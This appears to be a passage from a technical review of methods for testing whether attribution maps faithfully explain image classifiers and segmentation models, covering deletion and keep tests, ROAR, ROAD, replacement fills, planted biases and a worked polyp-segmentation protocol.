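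Generated content looks the most natural. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to repaint the patches of a photograph that the attribution map ranks highest. The model is prompted with the classifier's second most likely class, and the map does well if the classifier then switches to that class.

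Cohen and colleagues compared this test, which uses generated content, with three ordinary deletion tests by measuring how far each separated real attribution methods from a random choice of pixels. After they scaled each test's results to the same range, the average gaps on three convolutional networks were 0.22, 0.10 and 0.07 with the mean colour and 0.49, 0.55 and 0.69 with generated content. On these networks, all three ordinary tests ranked SmoothGrad first, while the test with generated content ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method, first. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad did well in the ordinary tests because removing its scattered pixels produces especially unnatural images.

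However, the new test can add evidence as well as remove it. If the generator paints a dog over part of a cat, the label may change because of the added dog rather than the cat's missing features. The test also works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably, which were 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for ResNet-50. As further support, 22 participants mostly preferred the maps that the test ranked highest, but their preference shows that those maps are plausible, not that they are faithful.

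In segmentation, the generator might also put back what the evaluator wanted to remove. If the bicycle under a cyclist is missing, the most natural fill is another bicycle.

With some transformers, an evaluator can leave patches out. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the removed patches from a vision transformer, and the transformer's own LIME map then did better than the other three maps in the deletion test. A segmentation model still has to label the missing patches, so an evaluator would have to hide their content while keeping their places in the output.

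### Holes that show the object's outline

The shape of a removed region can also carry information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network only on the masks that show which pixels an attribution method would remove. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the complete photographs. A second, small network could identify nearly every pixel that they had replaced with the mean colour.

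The first network had learned to use information in the masks, which ordinary training does not encourage a classifier to do. A segmentation model may not need to learn this separately, because it is already trained to find outlines. If an evaluator replaces the cyclist's whole body with the mean colour, the grey area still has the shape of her head, shoulders and legs, and the model may label it as rider from its outline alone.

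This makes deletion underestimate how much the model needed her pixels. The mask copy leaves the neatest outline, so the effect can lower its score in a deletion test over the whole image. In a keep test, the same outline helps the mask copy, as with MiSuRe's cut-outs.

An evaluator can check whether the outline of the grey area affects the score by painting the same shape onto an empty stretch of road in the original photograph. Suppose the region score is 0.40 after the rider's whole body has been painted grey. If the mean rider probability within the shape on the road rises from 0.01 to 0.35, much of the 0.40 probably comes from the outline. If it stays near 0.01, the bicycle or another part of the scene is the more likely reason.

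### ROAR retrains the network

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deal with unnatural images by training a new network on them. Their test for image classifiers, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels of each image with the mean colour.
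3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Mean-coloured pixels are then a normal part of the new network's input. If the network's accuracy is still low, the removed pixels probably contained information that the rest of the image did not.

Hooker and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on three sets of photographs. They replaced 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks on each altered set. On ImageNet, the original network's accuracy was 76.68%. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels lowered it to 0.5%, but networks retrained on images altered this way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, although the original network could not use it.

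The table shows the accuracy after retraining on the other two sets, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes), with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

| Pixels removed by | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| Plain gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
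| Edge filter | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Random choice | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 12.40% | 8.34% |

Three widely used methods did worse than random choice and worse than an edge filter, which doesn't use the network. Removing nine tenths of every image according to SmoothGrad lowered the networks' accuracy by less than two percentage points. Squared SmoothGrad, which squares the gradients before averaging them, did far better than random choice.

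Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods did worse than random choice at every share of removed pixels, but their full results contain an exception. With 10% of the pixels removed, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random choice on all three datasets (58.47% against 60.11% on Birdsnap). Part of the failure comes from the sign of the values, because a pixel with strong evidence against the class has a large negative value and ranks last. When the values were squared, so that only their size counted, the basic methods did slightly better than random choice.

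The paper acknowledges a more basic limitation of ROAR, which is that it tests a different network from the one the map explains. Model B, for example, labels the cyclist by the painted symbol beside her. A faithful map highlights the symbol, so ROAR removes it from every training image and trains a new network on the results. If that network learned to recognise cyclists by their bicycles instead, its accuracy would barely fall, and ROAR would give a poor score to a map that was right about model B.

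Retraining can also teach the network to use the positions of the missing pixels as an additional cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. The test also takes a lot of compute. With five shares of removed pixels and five networks for each share, an evaluator has to train 25 networks for every attribution method on every dataset.

### ROAD fills holes from their surroundings

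Rong and colleagues designed RemOve And Debias (ROAD) to hide the shape of the hole and avoid retraining. It estimates each missing pixel as a weighted mean of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{ij}=\tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}}x+\tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}}x$$

The first sum covers the four pixels above, below, left and right, and the second covers the four diagonal ones. Suppose a missing pixel has three dark pixels (value 0) on its left, three light pixels (value 1) on its right, and pixels of value 0.5 above and below. Its estimate is (0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 6 + (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 12 = 0.5. If some of its neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by how smoothly they fit.

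Rong and colleagues compared rankings of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under two removal orders. The usual deletion test removes the most relevant pixels first, while a gradual keep test removes the least relevant first. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
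| Deletion and keep, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Deletion and keep, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, deletion | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, keep | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The last two rows are the main argument for skipping retraining, because retraining hardly changes the ranking when removed pixels are filled in from their neighbours. Evaluating one method took about 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

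Changing the fill also reversed the results for individual methods. Among four versions of integrated gradients, the one averaged with SmoothGrad came last in the deletion test with retraining when the mean colour replaced the removed pixels, but first when the neighbour estimate was used.

Agreement between deletion and keep tests is weaker support for ROAD, since a good map can pass one and fail the other. Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement might not be desirable. The improvement was also less clear on Food 101, which has larger photographs. With the neighbour estimate, the two tests agreed more when the model was retrained, but slightly less when it was not retrained, as in ROAD.

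They also tried filling in the removed pixels with a generative network. It hid the gaps best, but it added new patterns to a dog and produced visible faults when 90% of the pixels were missing. They recommend the simpler estimate.

For segmentation, the neighbour estimate has the added weakness that it can make the test of the same map weak or strong, depending on whether the holes reach the edge of the object. A hole inside the cyclist's yellow jacket fills with yellow, so the test removes the seams and folds but leaves the colour. A hole that covers her whole body fills with colours from the road and the van behind her, which removes much more.

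### Blurring a map can raise its score

In both ROAR and ROAD, an attribution map can score better because of the shape of the regions removed. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps with a standard filter and repeated both tests. Across three datasets, nine maps and three shares of removed pixels, blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78.

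The filter uses only the finished map, so it cannot add information about the network. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score is not in itself evidence of a more informative map. That conclusion is sound, although blurring could sometimes make the map more accurate. If a map consists of the right values plus random noise, averaging neighbouring pixels can bring its ranking of pixels closer to the correct one.

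Their comparison of two random controls avoids this objection because neither control contains information about the network. They removed half the pixels from each CUB-200 bird photograph and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one random rectangle. The retrained network could infer scattered pixels from their neighbours, but it could not infer a missing head.

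Without retraining, scattered holes can do more damage than compact ones. This may be why SmoothGrad, whose maps are scattered, came first in the ordinary deletion tests of Cohen and colleagues but did so badly in ROAR. Smooth maps, such as those from RISE, would have the opposite advantage. Tests with any fill therefore need random patches of matching size and shape as a control.

### Four replacements on breast MRI scans

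*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared four replacements for removed pixels in breast MRI. Its model classifies a whole scan as no lesion, benign or malignant, and does not segment it.

The data were 1,022 scans of single breasts from the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge, including 116 test scans. The model, a Medical Slice Transformer, uses a pretrained vision transformer to compute features for each flat slice of a scan and a second transformer to combine them. The model labelled 57% of the test scans correctly.

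The researchers evaluated seven kinds of attribution map. Two used attention weights alone, three combined attention with gradients, and the other two were Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. For deletion, they removed patches in steps of 5%, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, where a smaller area is better.

Three of the four replacements changed the patches' brightness. "Black" and "white" set it to values far outside the range of the scans, and the third set it to the lowest brightness in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the image unchanged but prevented the transformer from using the selected patches. The table gives the areas for random choice and four of the methods that explain a particular class.

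| Method | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods scored about the same as random choice, with HiResCAM slightly worse. A model that had stopped responding to the scan would score about 0.33, because the probabilities of three classes average one third. The black patches seem to have nearly stopped the model from responding to the scan, whichever part they covered. With attention masking, the same maps scored clearly better than random choice.

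In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the replacement changed the methods' distance from random choice more than it changed their ranking. An evaluator who had used only black patches might have concluded that none of the maps was useful. Gradient Attention Rollout leads with black patches, Grad-CAM leads with white patches and with the lowest brightness, and the two tie under attention masking. But they are the best two methods in all four conditions, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap each time. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement.

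Under attention masking, Gradient Attention Rollout did better than Grad-CAM over the first 30% of the patches but worse on insertion. When the researchers averaged the maps over all three classes for a fair comparison with pure attention maps, Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475 and it lost its lead. For the same deletion test with attention masking, the paper lists another method, GMAR, at 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another. The second value would put GMAR behind HiResCAM.

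The study covers one model and one task, so its ranking of methods may not apply to segmentation. Its warning about black patches probably still applies, since they would also give a segmentation network brightness values absent from its training data. Attention masking cannot be used with the three convolutional networks that Sakib and colleagues tested.

### Learned noise on satellite images

One alternative to hand-picked fills is noise from a trained network. Shreim, Gizzini and Ghandour (2023) developed this method for segmentation in *Trainable Noise Model as an Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Method* and used it to evaluate Seg-Sobol, a perturbation method they adapted from image classification. Seg-Sobol covers the image with many different masks and estimates how much each area contributes to the variation in the total probability of the target class.

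The evaluation uses U-Noise, a network trained to add noise to an image without harming a segmentation model's accuracy. The pixels that receive little noise should be important. Shreim and colleagues multiply the image by the attribution map, which darkens areas with low attribution, and pass the result to U-Noise. They then compute the mean of the added noise and the mean of its square. Lower values are supposed to indicate a better map, because a good map should keep the pixels to which U-Noise adds little noise.

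On the WHU satellite images, where the task was to segment buildings, Seg-Grad-CAM++ received the least noise, followed by Seg-Sobol and then Seg-Grad-CAM. The order stayed the same when the researchers ignored noise values below zero. When they raised the cutoff to 0.1, Seg-Grad-CAM moved from last to first. The paper gives no independent reason to prefer one cutoff, so the results don't establish which map is best.

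U-Noise has the advantage of learning how much disturbance the segmentation model tolerates at each point in the image, so nobody has to choose a colour or blur to replace removed pixels. But the evaluation measures how U-Noise, not the segmentation model, responds to a darkened photograph, and U-Noise was trained on ordinary ones. The researchers reject another way of combining map and image because U-Noise had not been trained on such inputs, but the same objection applies to the method they chose.

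The total heat in a map could also affect the result. A map that is 1 everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged, so it may receive less noise than a selective map that turns most of the image dark. Running the all-1 map as a control would show whether the measure rewards broad maps. A more direct use of U-Noise would be to add its noise to the pixels that a map ranks lowest, run the segmentation model again and measure the region score.

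### When two maps swap ranks

An invented example shows how changing the fill can reverse a comparison. A cyclist wears a plain yellow jacket and a helmet with straps and air vents. One map ranks the jacket highest, and the other ranks the helmet and face highest. The evaluator replaces the same number of pixels for each map and for random patches of similar shape. The region score is 0.80 before replacement. The table shows the score after replacement, followed by the TDD.

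| Replacement | Jacket map | Helmet map | Random patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.40; 0.50 | 0.52; 0.35 | 0.64; 0.20 |
| Blur | 0.72; 0.10 | 0.56; 0.30 | 0.76; 0.05 |

The jacket map does better when the removed pixels are replaced with the mean colour, and the helmet map does better when they are blurred. Subtracting the random result changes neither outcome. One explanation is that the model uses the jacket's colour and the helmet's fine detail. The mean colour removes both, whereas blur removes the straps and vents but leaves the jacket yellow. The other explanation is that a large grey patch in the middle of her body disrupts the model's prediction, whatever the patch covers.

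A third replacement can distinguish between them. The evaluator recolours the jacket blue but keeps its folds and shading, so the image still looks natural. If the region score drops to 0.45, the yellow mattered. If it stays at 0.78, the grey patch caused most of the earlier fall, so the jacket map's better result meant little.

Evaluators should therefore repeat each test with several replacements that leave different information behind, such as the mean colour, a blur and a neighbour estimate. At least one should differ from the replacement the attribution method used to build its map, which matters most for occlusion. Sakib and colleagues use the mean value for deletion, insertion and off-target effects, so nobody knows yet whether their ranking would hold with another fill. Fernando and colleagues' finding that their trained attention map did worse than random choice is more convincing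 because it held with both the mean colour and a blur.

The results for each replacement should appear separately. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its main measures over black, mean and blurred replacements, which reduces the influence of any one fill but can hide a swap in the maps' ranking. In the example, the average TDD would be 0.30 for the jacket map and 0.325 for the helmet map, so the two would look nearly equal. Trędowicz and colleagues run separate deletion tests for two replacements, the mean colour and ROAD's neighbour estimate.

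If one map beats another with every replacement, the evaluator can say that it ranks the pixels better for this model. If the better map depends on the replacement, the evaluator has to name the replacement and make a narrower claim, for example that the helmet map is better at finding the fine detail the model needs.

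## Choosing measures and reporting results

Faithfulness measures can disagree even when they use the same replacement. According to Shanklin and colleagues, this happens because an attribution map can be interpreted as different claims about the model. A bright region could mean that the prediction depends on those pixels, that those pixels are enough for it, or that replacing them would change the score by a certain amount. They rewrote eight published measures in a common form and sorted them by the claim each one tests.

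| Claim | Published measures | Counterpart in segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| The values predict how much the score will change | infidelity, faithfulness correlation | infidelity, as in SegClarity |
| The prediction depends on the highlighted features | comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, prediction gap on important features | deletion test |
| The highlighted features are enough, or the others make no difference | sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features | keep test |

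### Three measures, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues built a model to prove that some of the three claims can be true while others are false. The model has four input features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three attributions for this model. The last two columns use the two features with the highest values.

| Attribution values | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score lost after deletion | Score left after keeping |
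|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 15 | 7 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 19 | 6 |

Each attribution scores better on one measure. The first exactly matches the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is zero. But the third and fourth features matter far more together than separately, and removing both lowers the score by 19 points, compared with 14 for removing the first two.

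The paper contains no experiments on images, so it shows that such reversals are possible but not how common they are. In the benchmark by Sakib and colleagues, occlusion ranked first on deletion and last on insertion, which suggests that reversals are not rare in segmentation.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators should choose a measure that fits the purpose of the explanation. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among the factors that cause it.

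Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor would. The ranking is defensible if the notice is meant to divide responsibility for the score, but much less so if it is meant to help people improve their applications.

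If a segmentation model needs both wheels to label a car, a Shapley value gives each wheel half the credit, while deleting one wheel at a time gives each the full effect. An engineer who wants to know what happens when mud covers one wheel needs the deletion result.

The paper recommends stating and justifying the explanation's claim, the altered inputs used to test it, and the method for combining the results. For a segmentation map, this means naming the test, the replacement used to alter the inputs, and the method of averaging over images.

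### Can one map be best on every measure?

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that a single explanation can be optimal on ten measures at once, including deletion, insertion and a correlation-based version of infidelity.

The proof assumes that each pixel can be assigned a value such that, for any two sets of pixels, removing the set with the larger total lowers the score at least as much as removing the other. If such values exist, ranking pixels by them is best for both deletion and insertion. The top 100 pixels have the largest total of any 100 pixels, so removing any other 100 would not lower the score more. The remaining pixels have the smallest total of any set of that size, so removing them lowers the score the least.

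The two papers do not conflict, because no such values exist for the model with four features. The first feature would need a higher value than the third, and the second a higher value than the fourth, so the first two would need a larger total than the last two. But removing the first two lowers the score by only 14 points, while removing the last two lowers it by 19.

Redundant evidence can also violate the assumption. Suppose replacing both wheels lowers the cyclist's region score by 0.50, replacing only one has no effect, and replacing her helmet lowers the score by 0.05. The helmet needs a higher value than the rear wheel, because replacing the rear wheel alone has no effect. But replacing both wheels lowers the score more than replacing the front wheel and the helmet, so the rear wheel needs a higher value than the helmet. Segmentation models probably violate the assumption often, since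 large objects contain a lot of redundant evidence.

Guo and colleagues also trained a network to produce attribution maps and tested it on 12 tasks with images, text and tables. It had the best average rank over the ten measures on every task, although it tied with other methods on two of the text tasks. On ImageNet, its average rank among 15 methods was between 3.3 and 4.4, depending on the classifier, whereas a map at the shared optimum would rank first on every measure. For one of the classifiers, the correlation between the values in its maps and the actual score changes was only 0.026, where 1 would be perfect.

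The comparison also favours their network. They trained it partly on existing maps that had passed a threshold on the same ten measures, and partly to maximise the correlation between its values and the score changes. Also, four of the ten measures remove the most important pixels first, so one kind of test counts four times in the average rank.

*Learn to Rank* has a similar problem because it trains its maps for deletion and insertion. To show that the gains don't just reflect this training, the paper also reports ROAD and a benchmark that compares maps with object masks. Both are useful, but ROAD is another removal test, and agreement with object masks measures plausibility. An independent test of faithfulness would have to change the image in a way that the training did not.

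Some duplication between tests is easy to avoid. For example, *READ* omits the test that deletes the least relevant regions first, because deleting the bottom 70% leaves the same regions as inserting the top 30%.

### Do the measures give repeatable results?

Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly with one another and that some depended strongly on settings their inventors had not documented. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises this earlier study and includes a reporting checklist, which recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree.

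Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, adapted Tomsett and colleagues' reliability tests, which come from psychology. They built two-by-two mosaics, each with two photographs of a target class and two of other classes. For each mosaic, they computed image classifiers' attribution maps for the target class and checked whether the maps placed positive values on the target photographs and negative values on the others. Their measures include precision, the share of positive attribution that falls on the target photographs, and sensitivity, the share of attribution on those photographs that is positive.

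To test repeatability, they treated each mosaic as a judge that ranks the attribution methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the judges agree. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. The table shows alpha for precision, with eight attribution methods.

| Mosaics | ResNet-50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
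| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The ranking was much more stable for classes that are easy to tell apart, and more stable for ResNet-50 than for VGG11. The ranking also differed between the two networks. On ImageNet, LIME had the highest mean precision with ResNet-50 but only the fifth highest with VGG11. No method did well on every measure. Scores for the same method varied widely between mosaics, so a comparison based on a handful of images could easily pick the wrong method.

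Different methods also scored poorly on different images. For the cats and cars, the correlation between any two methods' precision scores was at most 0.54 and mostly close to zero. A low score therefore usually reflects how one method handles an image, and another method may score well on the same image.

High agreement doesn't make a measure valid. With ResNet-50, sensitivity had an alpha of 0.98 on the mountain dogs, although the maps could barely separate the two breeds. One likely reason is that some methods produce hardly any negative values, so their sensitivity is close to 1 on every mosaic, wherever the heat lies, and the ranking hardly changes. Fresz and colleagues also warn that a single bright pixel can be enough for perfect scores, as in the pointing game.

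Their tests cover measures of where the heat lies, but not deletion or keep tests. The same check would be easy to run for TDD on the released results of Sakib and colleagues, by treating each image's scores as a separate rating of their four methods.

### Networks with a known answer

A more direct way to check an attribution method is to compare its maps with the true contributions of the pixels. Researchers can try to control those contributions by planting a cue in the training images, but the network may not use it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network labelled both images correctly and still made no mistakes when shown only the objects at the edge, but it did no better than chance with only the central objects. A map that highlighted the central object would have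 looked plausible but misidentified the object the network relied on.

They therefore set the network's weights by hand. Its task is to name the most common foreground colour in an image of coloured patches on a dark background. The first layers check whether a pixel's red, green and blue values each match a chosen number. For whole numbers, the check for a number $N$ is

$$I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

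where $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. For $N=5$, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0, and an input of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0. Three such checks identify a colour:

$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big)$$

This is 1 only if all three values match. The next layers count the matching pixels and use the count as the logit for that colour. If an image has 30 orange pixels and 20 blue ones, the logits are 30 and 20, and removing any orange pixel lowers the orange logit to 29. Every orange pixel therefore contributes equally to the label "orange", every blue pixel counts against it, and the background has no effect.

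Even on this simple network, many attribution methods did poorly. Zhang and colleagues counted a method as passing if its map agreed with the true contributions with an F1 score of at least 0.5. Occlusion and integrated gradients passed with the true background colour as the replacement but failed with black, a common default that is only slightly darker than the background. LIME passed or failed depending on how it divided the image into pieces. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for the class with evidence against it. Grad-CAM passed when the researchers considered only positive evidence and smoothed the true map to suit Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

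They also used the network to check the deletion and insertion tests. They ranked the attribution methods by agreement with the true contributions and compared that ranking with the one from each test. In a second version of the network, any unfamiliar colour disrupted the count unpredictably, much as a grey patch might disrupt a trained network.

| Test | Correlation with the true ranking | Correlation when unfamiliar colours disrupt the network |
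|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N replaces random sets of pixels and checks whether the score change matches the sum of those pixels' attribution values. The disruption made all three tests less accurate, and insertion results no longer gave any information about the true ranking. Without the disruption, insertion still reached only 0.42. Part of that gap may come from the comparison itself, because F1 depends on a map's values, while insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels.

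These results only partly apply to trained segmentation models. If a method fails on a network this simple, people need a good reason to trust it on a harder one. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method will work on a trained model, because a trained model relies on shapes, textures and redundant cues that the colour counter doesn't use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and they did not test transformers.

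The colour detector labels every pixel, so it could serve as a tiny segmentation model. But each label would depend only on the pixel at the same location, so the true map for a region would be the region itself, and a copy of the mask would be the perfect explanation. In a useful version, labels would also depend on context. For example, the detector could label orange pixels as "rider" only if there is a white pixel nearby.

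### A protocol for comparing maps

The following steps address the problems above in the order in which an evaluator meets them.

1. State the claim that the map has to support. The claim determines which test matters most, and an evaluator who chooses it after seeing the results can pick the test that favours a preferred map.
2. Fix the target region and say whether the mask is predicted or annotated. The choice decides whether pixels that the model missed count towards the region score.
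3. Add a random ranking and a mask copy. The random ranking shows how much damage any hole of that size does, and the mask copy shows whether the map adds anything to the segmentation.
4. Run deletion and keep tests with the same number of pixels for every map. Otherwise a map can win by highlighting a larger area.
5. Measure context separately, starting with how much the model depends on it. A test inside the target region cannot detect a cue outside it.
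6. Repeat the tests with different replacements, including one that the attribution method did not use to build its map. A lead that disappears with another fill may have come from the fill.
7. Test the attribution method on a model with a planted bias, after checking that the model uses the planted cue. The evaluator then knows one thing that a faithful map should highlight.
8. Compare the maps image by image and give a confidence interval for the mean difference. Two averages alone do not show whether the difference could be due to the choice of images.
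9. Report plausibility as a separate result. If an evaluator averages it with faithfulness, an attractive map can make up for a weak one.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* shows why the fourth step matters. Its classifier's Grad-CAM++ maps were compact and closely followed the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of the surroundings. When the classifier saw only the region that Grad-CAM++ highlighted, its confidence fell by 97.4% on average. The paper concludes that the sharper maps are less faithful because they leave out context that the classifier uses. That may be right, but a compact map also leaves fewer pixels visible, so the map's size could explain part of the drop. Trędowicz and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping exactly 10% or 20% of the pixels for every method.

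### Two maps of a polyp

In an invented example, a hospital uses a model that outlines polyps in colonoscopy images. Doctors often bring out biopsy forceps once they have found a polyp, so the developer worries that the model has learned to rely on the forceps. The developer has two attribution maps, one sharp and one blocky. The sharp map comes from a layer near the output and neatly traces each polyp. The blocky map comes from occlusion, which replaces cells of a 14 by 14 grid with the mean colour.

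Because the claim is that the highlighted pixels are the ones this model depends on, whether they lie on the polyp or around it, the deletion and context tests matter most. The evaluator uses 200 images from 200 patients, with the predicted mask as the target region. The mean region score is 0.80.

TDD is the deletion result and ODD is the context result, and higher is better for both. The keep test keeps as many pixels as the polyp contains and measures the Dice overlap between the new prediction and the original one. The random ranking uses compact patches about as large as the holes the maps produce.

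To plant the bias, the developer trains a second model on images with a small coloured square beside each polyp. Erasing the square lowers that model's region score, which confirms that the model uses the square. The evaluator then counts how often each map ranks the square among the top 20% of the outside pixels.

| Test | Sharp map | Blocky map | Random patches | Mask copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
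| Deletion, mean colour | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Deletion, blur | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Keep, mean colour | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Keep, blur | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Context, mean colour | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Context, blur | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Planted square found | 22% | 84% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of heat on the annotated polyp | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

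In the deletion and context tests, the mask copy matches the random patches because the pixels it has to rank are all tied.

To compare the maps image by image, the evaluator subtracts the sharp map's deletion result from the blocky map's for each image. With the mean colour, the 200 differences have a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The 95% confidence interval is

$$0.14\pm1.96\times\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{200}}\approx0.14\pm0.04$$

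or 0.10 to 0.18. With blur, the mean difference is 0.09, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.12. The blocky map therefore leads with a replacement that played no part in building it. The sharp map's lead over random patches with the mean colour is 0.02, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.05, so it could well be zero.

The intervals apply only to this trained model. If the 200 images had come from a few long videos, they would contain much less information, because neighbouring frames are very similar. The evaluator would then have to average the differences within each patient before calculating the interval.

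The sharp map does about as well as the mask copy on every test, so it adds almost nothing to the outline. The blocky map is better at finding the pixels the model depends on, both on the polyp and around it. Yet 17 of 20 doctors prefer the sharp map, and the share of its heat on the polyp is almost twice the blocky map's, so an evaluator who reported only plausibility would have recommended the less faithful map.

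The developer could redraw the blocky map more clearly for the doctors and label the most influential regions, but would need to repeat the tests if the redrawing changed which pixels stand out.

### What the developer and the clinician may conclude

The developer wants to know whether the model relies on the forceps, which are visible in 40 of the 200 images. In most of these, the blocky map ranks the forceps above everything else outside the polyp. The developer then paints bowel wall over the forceps and runs the model again. The region score falls from 0.80 to 0.45, whereas similar repainting elsewhere in the image lowers it only to 0.78.

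The developer may conclude that this model relies on forceps in these images, and can start collecting training images that show forceps without polyps. The repainting is the main evidence for that reliance, and the map showed where to look. The sharp map would have given the developer no reason to suspect the forceps.

The developer can't rule out shortcuts other than forceps, because the blocky map missed the planted square in 16% of images and a fainter cue could be harder to find. After retraining, the developer needs new maps because the old ones explain the previous model.

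A clinician looking at one patient's image and the model's outline wants to know whether to trust the outline. The sharp map cannot help, because it repeats the outline. The blocky map can help a little. If most of its heat lies on the forceps, the clinician has a good reason to examine the tissue without relying on the outline. Heat on the polyp is weak reassurance at best, because a model can use the tissue itself and still draw the wrong outline.

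The average results are also a poor guide to a single patient's image. Suppose the blocky map beat random patches in 156 of the 200 images but not in the other 44. The clinician cannot tell by looking which group a patient's image belongs to. The software could run the deletion test on that image and show the result beside the map. The clinician would learn from this only whether the model depends on the highlighted pixels, and would still have to judge whether the tissue is a polyp.

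### What the protocol costs

Most of the computation goes into building the blocky map. The table shows the number of model runs per image in the polyp example, with five random rankings and two replacements.

| Task | Runs per image |
|---|---|
| Original image | 1 |
| Occlusion map | 196 |
| Deletion: two maps and five random rankings | 14 |
| Keep: two maps, the mask copy and five random rankings | 16 |
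| Context: two maps and five random rankings | 14 |
| Replacing all the surroundings | 2 |
| Total | 243 |

The sharp map adds one backward pass. For 200 images, the total is 48,600 runs. These would take about eight minutes at 9.7 milliseconds each, the speed of the small forest-mapping network. A model that needs a tenth of a second per run would take 81 minutes.

Full curves require more computation. Testing 14 areas instead of one, as *READ* does, would raise the deletion and keep tests from 30 runs per image to 420. Trędowicz and colleagues use 128 levels in one of their deletion tests.

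The planted bias requires training a second model, which could take longer than all the other steps together. A single training run may give an unusual result, so two or three would be better. This is still far less training than ROAR requires, since ROAR needs 25 networks for every attribution method. A group that compares several methods can use the same biased models for all of them.

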